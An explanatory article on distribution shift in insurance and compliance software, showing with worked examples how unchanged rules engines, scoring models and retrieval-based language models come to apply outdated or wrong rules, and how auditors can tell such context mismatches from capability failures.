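# Distribution shift in compliance and insurance AI: how unchanged systems apply the wrong rule, and how to catch it

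## How these systems apply rules, and what distribution shift is

In statistics and machine learning, distribution shift is a difference between the cases used to build or test a system and the cases it processes in use. It matters in insurance and in compliance (the work of keeping a firm within the law) because both rely on software that applies rules to a steady stream of cases. Insurers use such software to price policies, accept or refuse applicants and settle claims. Banks use it to verify new customers' identities, check their names against sanctions lists and monitor payments for signs of money laundering. The rules come from statutes, regulators, contracts and the firm's own manuals. Both the rules and the customers change, while the software may run unchanged for years.

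### Four steps from facts to action

In an invented example, a pipe bursts in a flat on 3 March and ruins the floor. The owner, who lets the flat out, claims £4,000 from a household insurer. To decide the claim, a person or program must establish what broke, when it broke, what the repair costs, and how long the flat had stood empty (45 days, between two tenants).

The next step is to choose the governing rule, meaning the rule and version that apply to the case by law or contract. This insurer tightened its wording on 1 January. Policies that began or renewed before that date cover burst pipes in homes empty for up to 60 days, but for later policies the limit is 30 days. The owner last renewed in October, so the older wording governs, even though the pipe burst after the change. The home had been empty for 45 days, so the policy covers the claim, and the insurer owes £3,750 after deducting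 the £250 that the owner must bear. The last step is to act on the result by paying the claim, writing to the owner and filing the record.

A clerk who picked up the newer wording by mistake could have read it and counted the days correctly, and still refused a valid claim. We call this error a context mismatch.

A compliance check has the same four steps. When a company applies for a bank account, the bank first establishes who owns the company and in what shares. Second, it selects the governing rule, which depends on the country, the date and the type of customer. For example, the law might require the bank to identify everyone who holds more than 25% of an ordinary company, but everyone who holds more than 10% of a company in a high-risk class. Third, the bank applies the rule to the list of shareholders, so it would have to identify a shareholder with 20% only under the 10% threshold.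 Finally, it opens the account, asks for more documents, refuses the application, or reports the applicant to the authorities.

Rule selection is deciding which rule, and which version of it, governs a case, and rule application is working out what that rule implies for the facts. People tend to notice only the application. In an office that handles one product under one wording, selection takes no thought, so whoever sets up the office's software may never write it down as a step.

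### Where each kind of system keeps its rules

A rules engine is software that applies rules written by people and doesn't learn from data. Programmers or business staff enter the rules as code or as rows in a table, such as "if the home stood empty for more than 60 days, refuse the claim." Anyone with access can read a rule, and it changes only when somebody edits it. The code also chooses which rule to apply by checking the product and the renewal date, unless the programmers assumed there was only one policy wording and left out that check.

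Rules engines are old technology, and counts of "AI" can miss them. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state insurance regulators work together, has surveyed insurers about their use of AI since 2021. *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* (Cole, Fier and Marzen, 2026) reproduces the NAIC's definition of AI, which covers systems whose steps "were not configured in advance by a human programmer" and so excludes plain rules engines.

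A trained scoring model turns the recorded facts of a case into a number, such as the estimated probability that a claim is fraudulent. In a simple model, each fact has a weight, and a fixed formula converts the sum of the weighted facts into a number between 0 and 1. The weights are parameters, which are numbers learned from past cases rather than set by a programmer. Large models have millions of them. If the insurer's staff used to refuse claims on homes empty for longer than 60 days, a model trained on their decisions will tend to give such claims a low chance of payment. The rule exists in the model only as that tendency, and in all but the simplest models, nobody can look it up or amend it by hand. Firms usually add a written rule, such as sending every claim with a fraud score above 0.7 to an investigator, so many working systems combine a scoring model with a rules engine.

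A language model produces text a fragment at a time, using parameters learned from a very large body of writing. In a language model with retrieval, a search first fetches passages from a document store, such as a set of policy wordings or a compliance manual, and adds them to the model's input with the question. The rule is then in the retrieved text, so when the insurer adds a new wording to the store, the next answer can draw on it with no change to the model. The search largely determines which rule is used. This is a weak point because, if the store holds both the old wording and the January one, the passage that best matches the question may not be the one that governs the claim. The parameters also retain traces of any insurance documents in the training text, which can influence an answer when the search returns little of use.

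Not all firms that use language models use retrieval. DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026), a law firm's summary of a survey by the European Union's insurance supervisor, reports that 38% of responding insurers do. It also reports that 21% fine-tune, meaning they train an existing model further on internal data, which puts some of the firm's rules into the model's parameters. Another 27% do neither, so they depend on the model's original training and whatever their staff or software put into the question.

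### What training changes and what use leaves alone

Training is the process that sets the parameters. It starts from past cases, say n claims. Let xᵢ stand for the recorded facts of claim i and yᵢ for the decision that staff reached on it. The model f takes the facts and the parameters, θ, and gives a prediction, f(xᵢ; θ). A loss function L measures how far the prediction lies from the decision; it is close to zero where they agree and large where the model was confidently wrong. Training software adjusts θ, little by little, to make the average loss small:

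(1/n) × Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

This average is the training objective, the quantity that training adjusts the model to optimise. Here it measures how closely the model agrees with past decisions. The formula doesn't include the policy wording, which influences the model only to the extent that the staff who made those decisions followed it, and only in the version they had at the time.

After training, the developers save θ and install the model in the claims system, which computes f(x; θ) for each new claim. This computation uses the parameters but doesn't change them, so the model stays the same no matter how many claims it wrongly refuses. It doesn't use the training objective either, because the loss requires y, which a new claim doesn't have yet. In a language model with retrieval, new passages change the input but not the parameters.

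A model changes only if someone arranges for it to. A firm can retrain its model on newer cases or build one that keeps learning in use (the NAIC's definition includes systems that adjust to new data without manual intervention). Updates tend to be slow in regulated finance. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, a study of monitoring in fraud detection and similar fields, points to the strict quality assurance and manual validation that financial institutions require before new software goes live. A model in use therefore reflects a period that ended some time ago, even at a firm that retrains regularly.

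### Three ways the cases can shift

Let X be the recorded facts of a case and Y its right answer, such as covered or not covered, fraudulent or honest. P(X) describes how often each combination of facts occurs. P(Y|X), the probability of Y given X, describes how likely each answer is once the facts are known. P(Y) describes how common each answer is overall. Solozobov sorts drift by which of these three changes.

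Input shift, also called covariate shift, is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. Suppose the household insurer has always sold to families living in their own houses and now signs a contract with a landlords' association. Claims on flats that stood empty between tenants, once rare, become common. The policy wording has not changed, and the right answer for any given set of facts is still the same. A rules engine that contains the 60-day rule will handle the new claims as well as the old ones, but a scoring model may not, because it had few such claims to learn from and largely has to extrapolate.

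Rule shift is a change in P(Y|X), meaning that the right answer for the same recorded facts changes because the rule has changed. For example, before the insurer moved from 60 days to 30, a burst pipe in a home empty for 45 days was covered. After the move, it is no longer covered once the policy has renewed. If renewals are spread evenly through the year, the probability that a 45-day claim is covered falls from 1 in January to about one half at the end of June and 0 by the next January. A model trained on the previous year's claims keeps scoring them all as covered.

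Under this definition, whether a rule change shows up in the inputs depends partly on which facts somebody decided to record. If the claim record includes the version of the policy wording, the right answer for each version never changes. A new wording instead changes the mix of versions, so the same event becomes an input shift towards a wording absent from the training data.

Rule shift is one form of concept drift, the machine-learning term for any change in P(Y|X). Fraud can cause concept drift even when no rule has changed. Solozobov describes offenders who change their methods while keeping the statistical profile of legitimate transactions, so facts that used to indicate an honest customer no longer do.

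Outcome-frequency shift, or prior probability shift, is a change in P(Y). Suppose that fraud rises from 2% of claims to 6% in a recession, while fraudulent claims look much as they did before and honest ones do too. The insurer's model flags 80% of fraudulent claims and, wrongly, 5% of honest ones. The figures are invented, but the arithmetic is general:

| Per 10,000 claims | Fraud at 2% | Fraud at 6% |
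|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 160 | 480 |
| Honest claims flagged | 490 | 470 |
| Share of flagged claims that are fraudulent | 25% | 51% |
| Fraudulent claims missed | 40 | 120 |

The model still distinguishes fraudulent claims from honest ones as well as before. But the insurer now pays three times as many fraudulent claims, and its investigators have 950 files to open instead of 650. A score that used to correspond to a one-in-four chance of fraud now corresponds to about one in two, so the threshold chosen for the old fraud rate may no longer be suitable.

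P(Y) is the average of P(Y|X) over all incoming cases, so it can change only if P(X) or P(Y|X) changes, and in the recession both do. A separate name for a change in P(Y) is still useful because, if each kind of claim looks the same as before, the remedy may be as simple as correcting the scores for the new rate.

These shifts also differ in how easily a firm can notice them. According to Solozobov, input shift is visible in the incoming cases, outcome-frequency shift is partly visible, and a change in P(Y|X) cannot be seen without the true outcomes. None of them necessarily harms the insurer. For example, if the landlords' claims resemble the families' claims in every respect that affects cover, the shift does no damage. The NAIC's model bulletin on AI, as quoted by Cole and colleagues, defines "model drift" as a decay in performance that arises from differences between the training data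 and the data in use. By that definition, drift is the loss of performance, and distribution shift is a possible cause of it.

### How widely insurers and banks use such systems

Surveys measure how many firms use AI, not how many decisions involve it, and many count trials together with systems in daily use. In the NAIC's surveys, compiled by Cole and colleagues, 88% of car insurers (asked in 2021), 70% of home insurers and 58% of life insurers (both 2023) and 84% of health insurers (2025) used AI, planned to or were exploring it. NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence*, an overview page updated in April 2026, gives 92% for health. By the same broad measure, 80% of car insurers, 60% of home insurers and 54% of health insurers were using, planning or exploring AI for claims work. *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States* (Lawson, Goodwin and colleagues, 2026) reports that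 twelve states planned to try out a set of questionnaires between March and September 2026. One of the questionnaires measures how much AI an insurer uses, so firmer figures may follow.

In a survey summarised by DLA Piper, the European insurance supervisor EIOPA (2026) received responses from 347 insurers in 25 countries. Nearly two-thirds were using generative AI, which includes language models, though most were still at the proof-of-concept stage. About 64% of the uses were internal, such as extracting data from invoices and medical reports.

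Banks are at least as far along in adopting AI. More than 85% of the large banks that the European Central Bank supervises use it, according to a speech by one of its supervisors summarised in iason's *Regulatory/Supervisory Pills* (2026). Banks' uses include identifying new customers remotely, searching for patterns of money laundering and monitoring transactions in real time (European Banking Authority, 2025). Worldwide, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 81% of the financial firms it surveyed were adopting AI at some level. Older machine-learning methods (75%) were still slightly more common than generative AI (71%), and fraud detection was the most common risk and compliance use (57%).

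The most recent figures come from a survey that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published on 26 October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86% of the responding firms used AI, compared with 75% in 2024, although the regulators warn that the two samples are not directly comparable. Of the 105 firms that answered the detailed questions, 46% had AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) that act within predefined rules. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy, and no more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for sensitive steps such as initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers.

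## How unchanged logic comes to apply the wrong rule

The right answer to a case depends on the recorded facts and on which rule governs them. Software that takes account only of the facts can therefore start to go wrong without changing at all. To put this formally, keep X for the recorded facts and let C stand for the context, meaning everything else that fixes the governing rule, such as the version of the wording, the product and the country. The right answer is

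Y = g(X, C)

where g is the correct application of whichever rule C picks out.

Suppose that every case in the training data came from a single context, c₀, and that staff decided all of them correctly. Every decision then equals g(xᵢ, c₀), and a model that reproduces the decisions perfectly has learned the function f(x) = g(x, c₀). Nothing in the data could have taught it about C, because C never varied. If the firm goes on using the model under a new context, c₁, the output is still g(x, c₀), while the right answer is now g(x, c₁). The error rate is

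P(g(X, c₁) ≠ g(X, c₀))

or, in words, the share of incoming cases on which the two rules disagree. The model's parameters, its training objective and its ability to apply the old rule are exactly what they were. The formula also holds for a rules engine, except that there a programmer wrote g(x, c₀) by hand.

The length of an amendment has little to do with its effect, since changing one number can reverse the answer in thousands of cases. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (Lamaakal, 2026) reports tests in which revised rules changed the right answer for about 10.8% of stored records. An unchanged model scored 82.7%, about ten points below one retrained on the new answers.

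Machine-learning researchers have used a context variable before. *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) attributes changes in the data to a hidden variable C, and *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review of the field, also mentions hidden variables that nobody can measure directly. In *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (2022), the people monitoring a model supply C, such as the time of day or the weather, so the detector ignores changes that C explains. Insurance is closer to this last case because the firm has the renewal date and the wording on file somewhere, even if the model never receives them.

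### A leak exclusion that changes at renewal

Suppose a home insurer excludes damage from leaks that last more than 14 days. On 1 January it introduces new wording that excludes only leaks that last more than 30 days. Each policy runs for a year and switches to the new wording when it renews. Renewals are spread evenly over the year, and leaks of 15 to 30 days make up 12% of claims, whatever the month of renewal. The insurer's scoring model applies the old wording perfectly.

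After m months, m/12 of the policies have the new wording. The model is wrong only when the leak lasted 15 to 30 days and the policy has renewed, so its error rate is 12% × m/12, or m% of all claims. That is 1% at the end of January, 6% at the end of June and 12% at the end of the year. In each error, the model refuses a valid claim, so an insurer that receives 1,000 claims a month would wrongly refuse about 720 in the first year.

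Being more accurate under the old rule doesn't help. Once all the policies have renewed, a model that was right on 95% of claims of every kind under the old wording is wrong on 95% of the leaks of 15 to 30 days (11.4% of all claims) and on 5% of everything else (another 4.4%), for a total error rate of 15.8%. If it guessed at random on those leaks, its error rate would fall to 10.4%.

None of this shows in the incoming claims. Editing a contract doesn't change how pipes leak, so the distribution of leak durations, repair costs and house ages, P(X), stays the same. But the probability that the insurer owes money for a 20-day leak rises from 0 to 1. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026) give the general condition in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*. If only the mechanism that produces the answer changes, and the answer influences none of the inputs, then P(Y|X) changes and P(X) does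 not. Their simulated data behaved the same way.

The condition can fail in practice. Owners who hear about the new wording may start claiming for leaks they would once have paid for themselves, which changes the mix of claims. A field such as "claims paid in the last five years" also depends on the model's earlier decisions, although it won't rise while the model keeps refusing claims.

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, measured how little a monitor can detect under these conditions. They worked with tabular foundation models, which read a table of labelled examples and predict the labels of new rows, and built a monitor that works without labels for the new rows. They then changed the correct labels in ten datasets while trying to keep the inputs the same. Accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points. On nine of the ten datasets, the monitor's detection score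 (0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect) stayed within 0.03 of its value without the shift. On a credit default dataset, for example, accuracy fell by 66.5 points, but the score was 0.56, compared with 0.57 without the shift. The score rose on the tenth dataset, but only because the sampling had slightly changed the inputs. They conclude that no monitor without labels could have detected these changes.

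A standard repair for input shift also fails when the inputs have not changed. Developers reweight past cases so that their mix matches the new one, but as *Available Guardrails* (2026) points out, every weight equals 1 when P(X) is the same, so the weights correct nothing.

Retraining on new claims can't fix the problem if the policy's start date (the date on which the current year of cover began) is not an input. At month six, half of the 20-day leaks fall under each wording, and two such claims can have identical records but opposite correct answers. The model must give both the same answer, so it will be wrong about half of these claims whichever answer it gives, however many correct labels it has learned from. Half of 12% is 6%, so no retraining can get the error below 6% in that month. If q is the share of policies on the new wording, the lowest possible error is 12% × min(q, 1 − q).

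| Months since the change | Policies on the new wording | Error if every claim gets the 14-day limit | Error if every claim gets the 30-day limit | Lowest possible error without the start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| 3 | 25% | 3% | 9% | 3% |
| 6 | 50% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| 9 | 75% | 9% | 3% | 3% |
| 12 | 100% | 12% | 0% | 0% |

Even the last column is optimistic, because it assumes that the insurer trains the model on the current month's claims. Suppose the insurer instead retrains it every month on the previous twelve months of claims, all correctly labelled. Until month 12, most of the 15-to-30-day leaks in that data will be ones that were rightly refused, so the retrained model keeps refusing such leaks all year and does no better than the old one.

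If the system has the start date as an input, it can determine the limit for each claim with certainty, and the error can fall to zero in every month. Another field that tracks the start date, such as a policy number issued in sequence, might work almost as well.

### Amended rules, and cases that predate them

In the leak example, somebody amends a rule but the system stays the same. This can happen to all three kinds of system, because each keeps applying the old limit at least until somebody edits the code, retrains the model or updates the document store.

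A rule can also change while its text stays the same. In *Hicks v. American Integrity* (2018), decided by Florida's Fifth District Court of Appeal, a homeowner's policy excluded damage from constant or repeated leakage "over a period of 14 or more days". Hugh Hicks's refrigerator supply line leaked for five weeks or more while he was away, and the insurer refused the whole claim. The court held that the exclusion did not clearly apply to damage from the first 13 days, for which Hicks was claiming $40,926.77, and that the insurer would have to prove which losses came later. The leak dated from 2012, so the ruling determined how the exclusion applied to an event more than five years old.

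An insurer with a store of policy wordings would have had nothing in it to update after this decision. A system that could only accept or refuse a whole claim would also have been unable to apply the ruling, because the court required something in between.

Updating a system too broadly causes the opposite error, where the system applies a new rule to an old case. The UK tariff that fixes compensation for whiplash injuries rose by about 15% for accidents on or after 31 May 2025, according to *Revised whiplash tariff now approved* (2025), a notice from the official claims portal, Official Injury Claim. The original tariff still applies to earlier accidents, according to the law firm Kennedys' *Personal injury brief market insights July 2025* (2025). An insurer that overwrote the old amounts would overpay every open claim for an earlier accident.

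The leak insurer would make the same mistake if on 1 January it changed the limit from 14 to 30 days for every claim. It would wrongly pay 12% of claims at first and (12 − m)% after m months, so for the first half of the year it would make more errors than if it had kept the 14-day limit. The whiplash rule depends on the date of the accident, while the leak rule depends on the date the policy last started or renewed. A programmer who copied the whiplash check into the home insurance system would therefore give the 30-day limit to every leak since 1 January, with the same error rate of (12 − m)%.

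Rules engines and document stores are most exposed to this problem, because one edit or one deleted file changes every later decision. A scoring model has the same problem if its developers retrain it only on claims under the new wording.

### New products, places and customers

A system can apply the wrong rule when the firm uses it for a new product, even if the existing rules stay the same. Suppose the leak insurer launches a holiday-home policy that excludes leaks of more than 7 days, and processes the claims through its existing system. If holiday homes produce a tenth of all claims, and three in ten of those concern leaks of 8 to 14 days, the system wrongly pays 3% of all claims. A rules engine makes this error if its code doesn't check the product. A scoring model makes it if the product is not an input or never varied in the training data. A language model can make it if nobody has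 added the holiday-home wording to the store it searches. The search will then return the closest match, the ordinary household wording, and the model may give a fluent, accurately quoted answer based on the wrong policy.

Moving a system to another country or state carries the same risk, even if the policy wording stays the same. The reading in *Hicks*, for example, came from a Florida court, and judges elsewhere may read the same sentence differently. US bank regulators treat any such extension as a risk in itself. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with two other agencies in April 2026, advises banks to analyse the new use and review existing controls when they extend a model beyond its original application.

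New customers sometimes fall under a different rule. For example, a bank that has served only ordinary companies may take on its first client from a high-risk class, for which the law sets a lower shareholding threshold. This context mismatch can affect any system that doesn't record the client's class. Often, though, the same rule applies and only the mix of cases has changed. This input shift may make a scoring model less accurate, but it doesn't make the model apply the wrong rule.

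A change of customers can still increase the errors caused by a rule shift that is already under way. Suppose the leak insurer signs up many owners who travel a lot and find their leaks late, and leaks of 15 to 30 days rise from 12% of claims to 30%. The old model's error rate at month m is then 2.5m% instead of m%, so at month six it is 15% instead of 6%. Similarly, in simulations by Barboza and colleagues, accuracy generally fell further when a change in the rule coincided with another kind of shift.

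### Fields that change meaning and filters that miss cases

A software rule refers to the contents of a field, and the field's meaning depends on how people and programs fill it in. For example, the leak insurer's claim form might once have asked how many days the leak had lasted, while a redesigned form asks how many days ago the owner discovered it and stores the answer in the same field. If an owner comes home to a 40-day leak and reports it the next day, the system now records one day and pays the claim. The instruction "refuse if the number is above 14" has not changed, but in effect it is now a rule about late reporting.

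This can affect every kind of system, because all of them depend on the record. A language model may have some protection if its input includes the question from the form, but none if it receives only the number. A field can also mislead when someone reuses it for a new purpose, as in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which treated annual income as if people had earned it evenly through the year.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) separates changes in the population from changes in how software records it. Its example is a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If fewer subscribers listen, recorded activity falls and more subscribers leave. If the software fails to match subscribers to their listening logs and fills the gaps with zeros, recorded activity also falls, but subscribers are no more likely to leave.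 In the model's data, the second case looks like concept drift, because subscribers with zero recorded activity no longer behave as such subscribers did in the training data.

Mistaking a data fault for a real change in subscribers can make estimates of a model's accuracy worse. The researchers set the recorded activity of a random half of the subscribers to zero, then estimated the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, without using the new outcomes. A method that assumed the subscribers themselves had changed was off by 0.16 on average, compared with 0.09 for assuming that nothing had happened. The right response to such a fault is to repair the data feed, because retraining would fit the model to the broken records.

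Errors also arise earlier, in the filters that most firms use to decide which cases go to which rule and which need no check. Suppose the leak insurer correctly builds a separate module for the 30-day wording and sends policies there by start date, but somebody types 1 February instead of 1 January as the cutoff. The policies that renewed in January, a twelfth of the total, go to the old module for a year. The insurer wrongly refuses 1% of all claims, even though both modules pass every test of their own logic.

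A filter that leaves cases out is harder to notice because it produces no decision to dispute. Britain's Starling Bank, for example, screened its customers for years against only part of the sanctions list. Filters are usually hand-written rules, even when they feed a scoring model or a language model, so this fault can occur with any type of system. When a language model uses retrieval, the search often filters by product or date, so it can miss a mislabelled document.

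### Changes that arrive from suppliers

In the cases so far, somebody inside the firm could have known about the change, but when a firm buys its software, a supplier may make the change instead. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, describes this problem for language models built into products such as clinical-trial software. Suppliers release new versions of the model, developers revise the retrieval process and the prompt templates (standing instructions sent with each question), and people update the documentation in the document store. Any of these changes can alter the product's behaviour "without any visible code modification in the host application".

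Each of them can also change which rule the system applies. Suppose the leak insurer uses a language model with retrieval, and its store correctly holds both wordings. A new version of the model might rely more on its training and less on the retrieved passage, and so revert to a 14-day limit common in other insurers' policies. A shorter prompt might omit the instruction to use the wording in force when the policy started. A search adjusted to favour recent documents would return the 30-day wording for every claim, and the error rate would immediately jump to (12 − m)%. Deleting the "superseded" wording from the store would have the same effect, because that wording still governs every policy that hasn't renewed.

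Zhou's own example, an assistant that answers questions about a clinical research platform, has a similar weakness. Zhou notes that it could mix old and current procedures in its answers. The framework is a proposal illustrated by one product, so it doesn't show how often updates cause such errors in insurance or banking.

Zhou recommends rerunning a frozen set of test cases after any change to the model version, the prompt templates or the search ranking, and after major updates to the documents. The firm compares the new answers with the earlier ones and looks for new factual errors or weakened refusals, without requiring identical text. This works only if the firm learns of the change, which for a hosted model may depend on the supplier's release notes. The tests can also miss errors after a rule changes. If the insurer froze its test cases before 1 January, the expected answers all use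 the 14-day limit. A system that wrongly kept the old limit for renewed policies would pass, and a correctly updated one might fail unless the cases include start dates.

Vendors can change other kinds of system too, by retraining a fraud score on claims from different insurers, redefining a field in the data they sell, or sending out new threshold tables for a rules engine. The Federal Reserve and its fellow regulators note that a bank may never receive the code, data or methodology behind a model it buys, and advise banks to keep monitoring whether the model remains fit for purpose. However, their guidance excludes generative AI and most purely rule-based software, leaving banks to choose suitable controls for these through their own risk management.

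### Whether the objective was simply badly chosen

A sceptic could say that this is just a familiar mistake: the insurer trained its model to agree with past decisions when it wanted the model to apply the governing rule. On this view, the model does what it was trained to do, and the remedy is a better training objective.

But suppose the insurer had used the ideal objective from the start, and had penalised every departure from the rule that truly governed each claim:

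(1/n) × Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ; θ), g(xᵢ, cᵢ))

Before the change, every claim fell under the old wording, so cᵢ = c₀ for all of them. If staff had decided those claims correctly, each g(xᵢ, c₀) equals the past decision yᵢ, so the ideal objective is numerically identical to the one the insurer used, and training would produce the same model. No way of scoring answers on those claims could have distinguished "apply the 14-day limit" from "apply whatever limit is in force", because the two rules always gave the same answer.

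Rules engines are further evidence against the sceptic, because they make the same errors without having a training objective. The Federal Reserve guidance allows for such errors when it states that even a sound model, with "accurate outputs consistent with the model's design objective", can carry high risk if a bank misapplies it.

The objection is right about cases where staff used to refuse valid claims. A model trained to agree with them will refuse valid claims too, and a better objective would have helped. But that fault is there from the first day and shows up on claims under the old wording, whereas a context mismatch begins when the context changes.

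The insurer can also fairly be blamed for not foreseeing that wordings change. Its mistakes were in the inputs it chose and the limits it set on the model's use, not in the objective. A team that blames the objective may redesign the loss function and retrain the model, only to find it still wrong on 6% of claims at month six. If the team keeps the old loss function, adds the start date and trains on enough claims from both wordings, the error can fall to zero.

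## Telling a capability failure from a context mismatch

A wrong decision looks the same to a customer whether the software used the wrong rule or misapplied the right one. The firm needs to know which happened because the repairs have little in common. Switching to a stronger model won't help if the old one was never given the rule in force. If the model had the right rule but calculated incorrectly, reorganizing the stored rules won't fix the error.

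A capability failure is an error that remains when the system has the right facts and the governing rule. A context mismatch is an error the system makes by correctly following a rule that does not govern the case. As before, g(x, c) is the right answer to a case with true facts x in context c. In a capability failure, the system has both x and c but still returns something other than g(x, c). In a context mismatch, it returns g(x, c′), the right answer for some other context c′, which differs from g(x, c).

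The bank in the earlier example must identify shareholders above 25% in an ordinary company, but above 10% in a high-risk one. Suppose a high-risk company applies for an account and its four shareholders hold 40%, 28%, 20% and 12%, so the bank has to identify all of them. Software that lists only the 40% and 28% holders has correctly followed the rule for ordinary companies, but this company is high-risk, so the error is a context mismatch. If the software was given the 10% rule and still leaves out the 12% holder, the error is a capability failure.

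### The correct-rule test

In the correct-rule test, an auditor reruns a wrongly decided case with the governing rule supplied to see whether the error disappears. The auditor first records which rule the system originally used. A rules engine can log the rule it applied, and for a language model with retrieval, the firm can save the retrieved passages. These passages only suggest which rule the model used, since it may have relied on its training instead. Changing one fact at a time is more reliable. If the auditor tries ownership stakes of 9%, 11%, 24% and 26%, and the output changes only between 24% and 26%, the system is in effect using the 25% threshold, whatever passage it quotes. This method also works on a scoring model, which contains no text to inspect.

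The auditor then works out what that rule implies for the recorded facts and compares the result with the output. A list of the 40% and 28% holders follows from the 25% rule. If the output adds only the 20% holder to that list, it matches neither threshold, so the system misapplied whichever rule it had.

Next, someone determines the governing rule from the statute, the dates and the client's class, without looking at the system's choice. One person's answer may not be enough, because experts pick wrong rules too. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) describes an experiment in which judges and the language model GPT-4o sometimes chose the wrong US state's law. Two judges, for example, chose Nebraska law over Kansas law and cited a public policy exception to avoid Kansas's cap on damages. If qualified people still disagree after discussing a case, the auditor should record it as unresolved.

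The rerun changes only the rule and keeps the model version, instructions and recorded facts the same. For a language model, the auditor replaces the retrieved passages with the governing text. For a rules engine, the auditor forces the right version of the rule, and any error that remains is usually a coding mistake. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) explains that if somebody turns legislation into the wrong formula, software that decides eligibility will execute the formula perfectly and still give the wrong result.

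Most scoring models can't take a rule as an input, so the auditor has to diagnose the failure from many cases. If the model's decisions match the old rule in almost every case, and nearly all its errors occur where the old and new rules differ, a context mismatch is the most likely explanation.

Supplying a wrong rule on purpose also helps. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) describes a similar formal test for models that handle images as well as text. It compares a model's performance on a task when the earlier results the task depends on are not supplied, supplied correctly, or corrupted. If the bank's system returns two names under the 25% rule and four under the 10% rule, it is following the text it receives. If it returns four under both, it got its answer from somewhere else, perhaps its training, and the rerun has not shown that the missing rule caused the original error.

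Language models can also change their answers for no visible reason. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked leading models 500 hard questions drawn from real cases, repeating each one several times in identical wording. The models sometimes favoured one party and sometimes the other on the same question, even with the randomness setting at zero. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) warns against diagnosing a capability failure from one failed item, because the failure may come from unstable output, ambiguous wording or an error in reading the answer.

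The same caution applies to a single success. If a model gets a case right half the time regardless of the rule it receives, one rerun will appear to fix the error half the time. Such a model would get five independent reruns all right only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). The auditor should also repeat the original run to check whether the error recurs.

Finally, the auditor checks the reasoning. In a case from *RGDT-Bench* (2026), eligibility depended on whether a man had received treatment and was likely to be discharged from the army for disability. The file recorded only that he had served and lost a leg. The model correctly answered that the evidence was insufficient, but its reasoning included the unsupported assumption that he was "likely discharged". A right answer also doesn't prove that the model used the text it received. In tests reported in *Sufficient Context* (2024), models answered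 35% to 62% of questions correctly even though the supplied text did not contain enough information, mostly, it seems, because they had learned the answers in training. Changing the facts slightly near a threshold can reveal that an answer was right by luck, even when the written explanation looks sound.

### Sorting 100 errors

Suppose the bank's auditor collects 100 ownership checks that a language model with retrieval got wrong. The auditor reruns each one, supplying the governing rule and leaving the recorded facts unchanged. If the result is still wrong, the auditor corrects any wrong facts and runs the case again.

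| Rule originally used | Result with the governing rule | Result with the facts corrected too | Diagnosis | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right in every run, with sound reasoning | Not needed | Context mismatch | 46 |
| Wrong | Right, but with faulty reasoning in this run or the original | Not needed | Mixed: wrong rule and capability failure | 5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Mixed: wrong rule and capability failure | 8 |
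| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Mixed: wrong rule and wrong facts | 6 |
| Governing | Wrong | Right | Wrong facts | 9 |
| Governing | Wrong | Wrong | Capability failure | 19 |
| Governing | Right in some runs only | Not needed | Capability failure (unstable) | 7 |

Wrong facts need their own row because they fit neither definition. If a clerk typed 2% instead of 20%, the model applied the right rule to the wrong number. If the model misread a scanned share register, the capability failure is in document reading, which the auditor can test separately. The 19 plain capability failures would include cases like one in *RuleWeaver* (2026), where a model found the relevant rule but reversed its exception and so reached the opposite legal conclusion.

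If the seven unstable cases had happened to come out right on a single rerun, 58 errors would have disappeared when the auditor supplied the rule (46 + 5 + 7), but only 46 of them were clean context mismatches. The system used a wrong rule in 65 of the 100 cases, but perfect rule selection alone would reliably remove only 46 errors. Perfect facts alone would remove 9 and perfect application alone 26, and the remaining 19 need two repairs each. With a sample of 100, the 46% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

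In *RuleTrek*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested eleven language models on 240 tasks in tax, procurement, cybersecurity and three other fields. The models had to search through files for both the facts and the rules. In a second condition, the researchers supplied the necessary rules, which experts had checked. This raised the average scores of the seven models they compared directly by only 3.79 to 8.15 points out of 100. The best model, GPT-6.1-Sol, went from 55.29 to 60.43. Yet when the researchers traced its failures to the earliest decisive error, 54.9% began with the model choosing the wrong rules even though it had the relevant evidence.

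Both findings can be true. The tasks involved nine rules on average, so a model that started with the wrong set could easily have made another mistake after receiving the right one. The benefit also varied by field, with GPT-6.1-Sol gaining about 16 points in procurement and less than one in tax. This suggests a bank should test its own cases rather than rely on a ratio measured elsewhere.

The auditor also can't tell from a batch of errors how often the system uses a wrong rule but still reaches the correct decision. For example, if two people each own half of a high-risk company, both thresholds give the same list. To count such cases, the auditor also has to put a sample of correct decisions through the first steps of the test.

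### Ability when the rules are fixed

*InsClaimBench* (October 2026) shows how well current models apply insurance rules when they don't have to choose the rule. Researchers at Fudan and Nanjing universities built 3,780 synthetic claims in car, property and health insurance and tested six language models on them. They broke each claim into small rules that are either true or false on the evidence, such as whether a customer deliberately left something out of an application. For each judgement, the model received the full claim file and the original text of the rule. This is close to the rerun in the correct-rule test, so a wrong answer is good evidence of a capability failure.

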